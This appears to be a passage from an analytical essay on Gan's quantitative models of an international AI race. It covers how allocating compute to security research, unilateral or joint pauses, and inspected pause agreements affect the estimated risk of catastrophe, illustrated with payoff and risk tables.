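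The model begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country takes 18 months, like the company in that paper, and splits its compute the same way: 50% for capability research, 5% for security research and 45% for customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles its speed, but research also becomes ten times faster as the AI systems improve. The first half of the progress therefore takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

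The chance of a catastrophe in any month is

(danger of running the current model + danger of building a better one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of security knowledge. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. That helps most near the end, because Gan places three quarters of the full-speed danger in the second half of the journey. How fast S grows depends on security's share of compute:

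learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(share ÷ 5%)

Raising the share of compute from 5% to 25% makes ordinary learning only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of that learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. The table applies the two formulas to one year of research.

| Security's share of compute | Learning speed | Danger left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 60% |
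| 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 55% | 2.2 | 11% |

The last row shows a pause in which the leader moves all its capability compute into security research. With eleven times their usual compute, security researchers learn only about twice as much a month, so in this model they need time at least as much as chips.

A rival country starts six months behind and never slows down. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, and its security knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. If the leader stops, the rival soon has little left to copy. With steady research speeds,

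catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9, a six-month lead takes 12 months to close. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards, which implies that copying supplies 81% of the rival's progress at the start. A rival that copied nothing would catch up in six months.

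The next table compares five policies for the leader. The finishing dates and the amount of security learning come from Gan's equations, assuming that each pause comes at the start. Security learning is measured in months of learning at the ordinary rate.

| Leader's policy | Leader finishes | Security learning | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both run to completion |
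|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | Month 18 | 18 months' worth | 80% | 99% |
| Race with 25% of compute for security, taken from customers | Month 18 | 29 | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | Month 23 | 17 | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, capability compute moved to security | Month 23 | 37 | 29% | 94% |
| Slow development: 5% capability, 25% security | Month 33 | 54 | 41% | 86% |

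In the first column of probabilities, a pause without security research achieves little. The leader learns at half speed for a year, then restarts with four times as many chips and finishes about 11 months later, compared with 18 months if it had raced. It ends up knowing slightly less about security than if it had raced. The probability falls to 71%, mainly because the leader spends fewer months running each dangerous model. The same pause with security research cuts the probability to 29% and delays the finish by only five months. These two rows most clearly support combining a slowdown with a security budget.

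However, the model understates the danger of sudden jumps in capability, because it assigns the same danger to a step whether it takes a month or a year. It therefore leaves out the main harm that critics expect from an overhang.

Slow development reduces the risk from the leader's own systems even further than the pause does, with catastrophes in 11% of cases rather than 19%. But it gives the rival more time to reach the dangerous stages, and the rival's systems add another 31 percentage points. Two of Gan's other policies increase the overall risk for the same reason. One requires researchers to use an older model, much as Amodei's waiting period would. It lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 68% when there is no rival, but raises the overall risk from 80% to 87% when there is one. The other, a ceiling on monthly risk, raises it to 97%. Both slow the leader at the end, when models are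 most dangerous, and let the rival catch up then. A wait of 60 to 90 days might have a smaller effect, but its supporters need to explain how they would deal with development abroad.

The last column drops the main results' optimistic assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to defend everyone. If the leader cannot do this, the rival completes its own development with little security knowledge, and disaster becomes very likely whatever the leader does. Even the pause with security research then leaves a 94% risk. That falls to 62% if the rival's security knowledge grows at the leader's ordinary rate, and to 47% if the rival adopts half of the leader's progress. A leader that expected this case would have a strong reason to give its security research away.

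### Whose compute pays for security

In his paper on security compute, Gan also asks when the extra compute should come from capability research instead of from customers. Taking it from capability research gives security knowledge more time to grow, but customers wait longer for the finished model and for the chips that would be freed once it is finished.

The better choice depends on how many of those released chips could serve customers. When development runs at full speed, customers have 45% of compute. If they would have less than about 63.5% after development ended, capability research should give up some compute too. If they could use all the released chips, customers alone should give up compute. But according to one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, Gan finds it better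 to take compute from capability research even if customers could use every released chip.

Gan finds that when the security budget is modest, also slowing capability research hardly affects safety. Taking all the compute for security from customers comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research. Slowing matters more when the budget is large, because customers then have less compute left to give up. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a security share before it knows how well the research works, unless the research also speeds up capability.

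This paper does not model an active rival, only a deadline that limits how long development can be delayed. Its case for taking compute from capability research is therefore weaker for a country that fears being overtaken.

### Why a pause agreement weakens

If both countries pause for 12 months and continue security research, *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the risk at 27%, hardly better than the 29% for a pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can last longer, because neither country is catching up. The risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months. If finishing first does not end the danger, though, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

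Each country would gain more by cheating on a pause. Gan values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4, or 2 for each country if two competing countries share control. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table gives all four outcomes.

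| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, rival 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, rival 0.6 | 1.0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs inspectors. If they catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts development and both end up in the race, which is worth 1.0 to each. Cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2, and complying is worth 2.5. A country therefore does better by complying if it expects to be caught at least 32% of the time, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

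Inspectors must detect a secret programme before the cheating country catches up. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a programme that starts later has more chips and needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Inspectors then have to detect cheating faster, which costs more. Neither country will accept an inspection cost above 1.5, because it gains only that much by cooperating instead of racing.

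| Month of the pause | Time the rival needs to catch up in secret | Cost of enough inspection | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the rival could catch up in 6.89 months.

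The agreement lasts longer if it also commits both countries to do as much security research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. Gan's simulation suggests that the research cuts the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by 32%, so he lowers the 10% risk in the game to 6.8%. Cooperating is then worth about 2.6. Cheating is worth the same as before, so each country has less reason to cheat, and both will pay more for inspection. The agreement now holds until month 25.5. In this model, funding security research therefore lowers the risk and also gives both governments more reason to stay in the agreement.

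Cheaper inspection helps more. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. With a two-month delay in restarting, the agreement ends sooner, in month 10.9. A rival six months behind the leader but with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the standard inspection cost. China has far less compute than the United States today, so by this reasoning a treaty would be easier to keep now than after China caught up in compute.

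Gan assumes that compute will keep growing. If a treaty also stopped production of chips that can train models, as Fithian and his co-authors propose, the catch-up time would shrink much more slowly or not at all. Anthropic's computing deals would have the opposite effect, because the chips a company collects while it slows development would let it break out quickly later.

The dates are less reliable than the mechanism. Gan says he has no evidence to guide his values for survival and control. He also counts a country as beaten once its rival overtakes it, although in his simulation a leader that did nothing throughout a 36-month pause would still finish first. With inspection that only just deters cheating, 68% of secret programmes would succeed. Even the most inspection that both countries would buy at the start leaves a secret programme about a 51% chance of success, which few defence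 ministries would accept.

The game's 40% risk from racing is also lower than the 80% in his simulation. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would get 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 by restarting, so it would rather keep waiting. The rival would know this, so the threat of restarting, which holds the agreement together, would not be credible. Security research during the first 6.1 months lowers the risk of racing enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

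Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and both sides do their research in the open. The agreement would have to hold through the five-year pause, which is more than twice as long as Gan's agreement lasts with matched security research. The pause would also begin at a higher level of capability than the one he models, so his dates do not apply directly to Plan A. The plan's strict inspections could make cheating easier to catch, but its negotiators would still need to limit the growth of compute or tighten the inspections every year.
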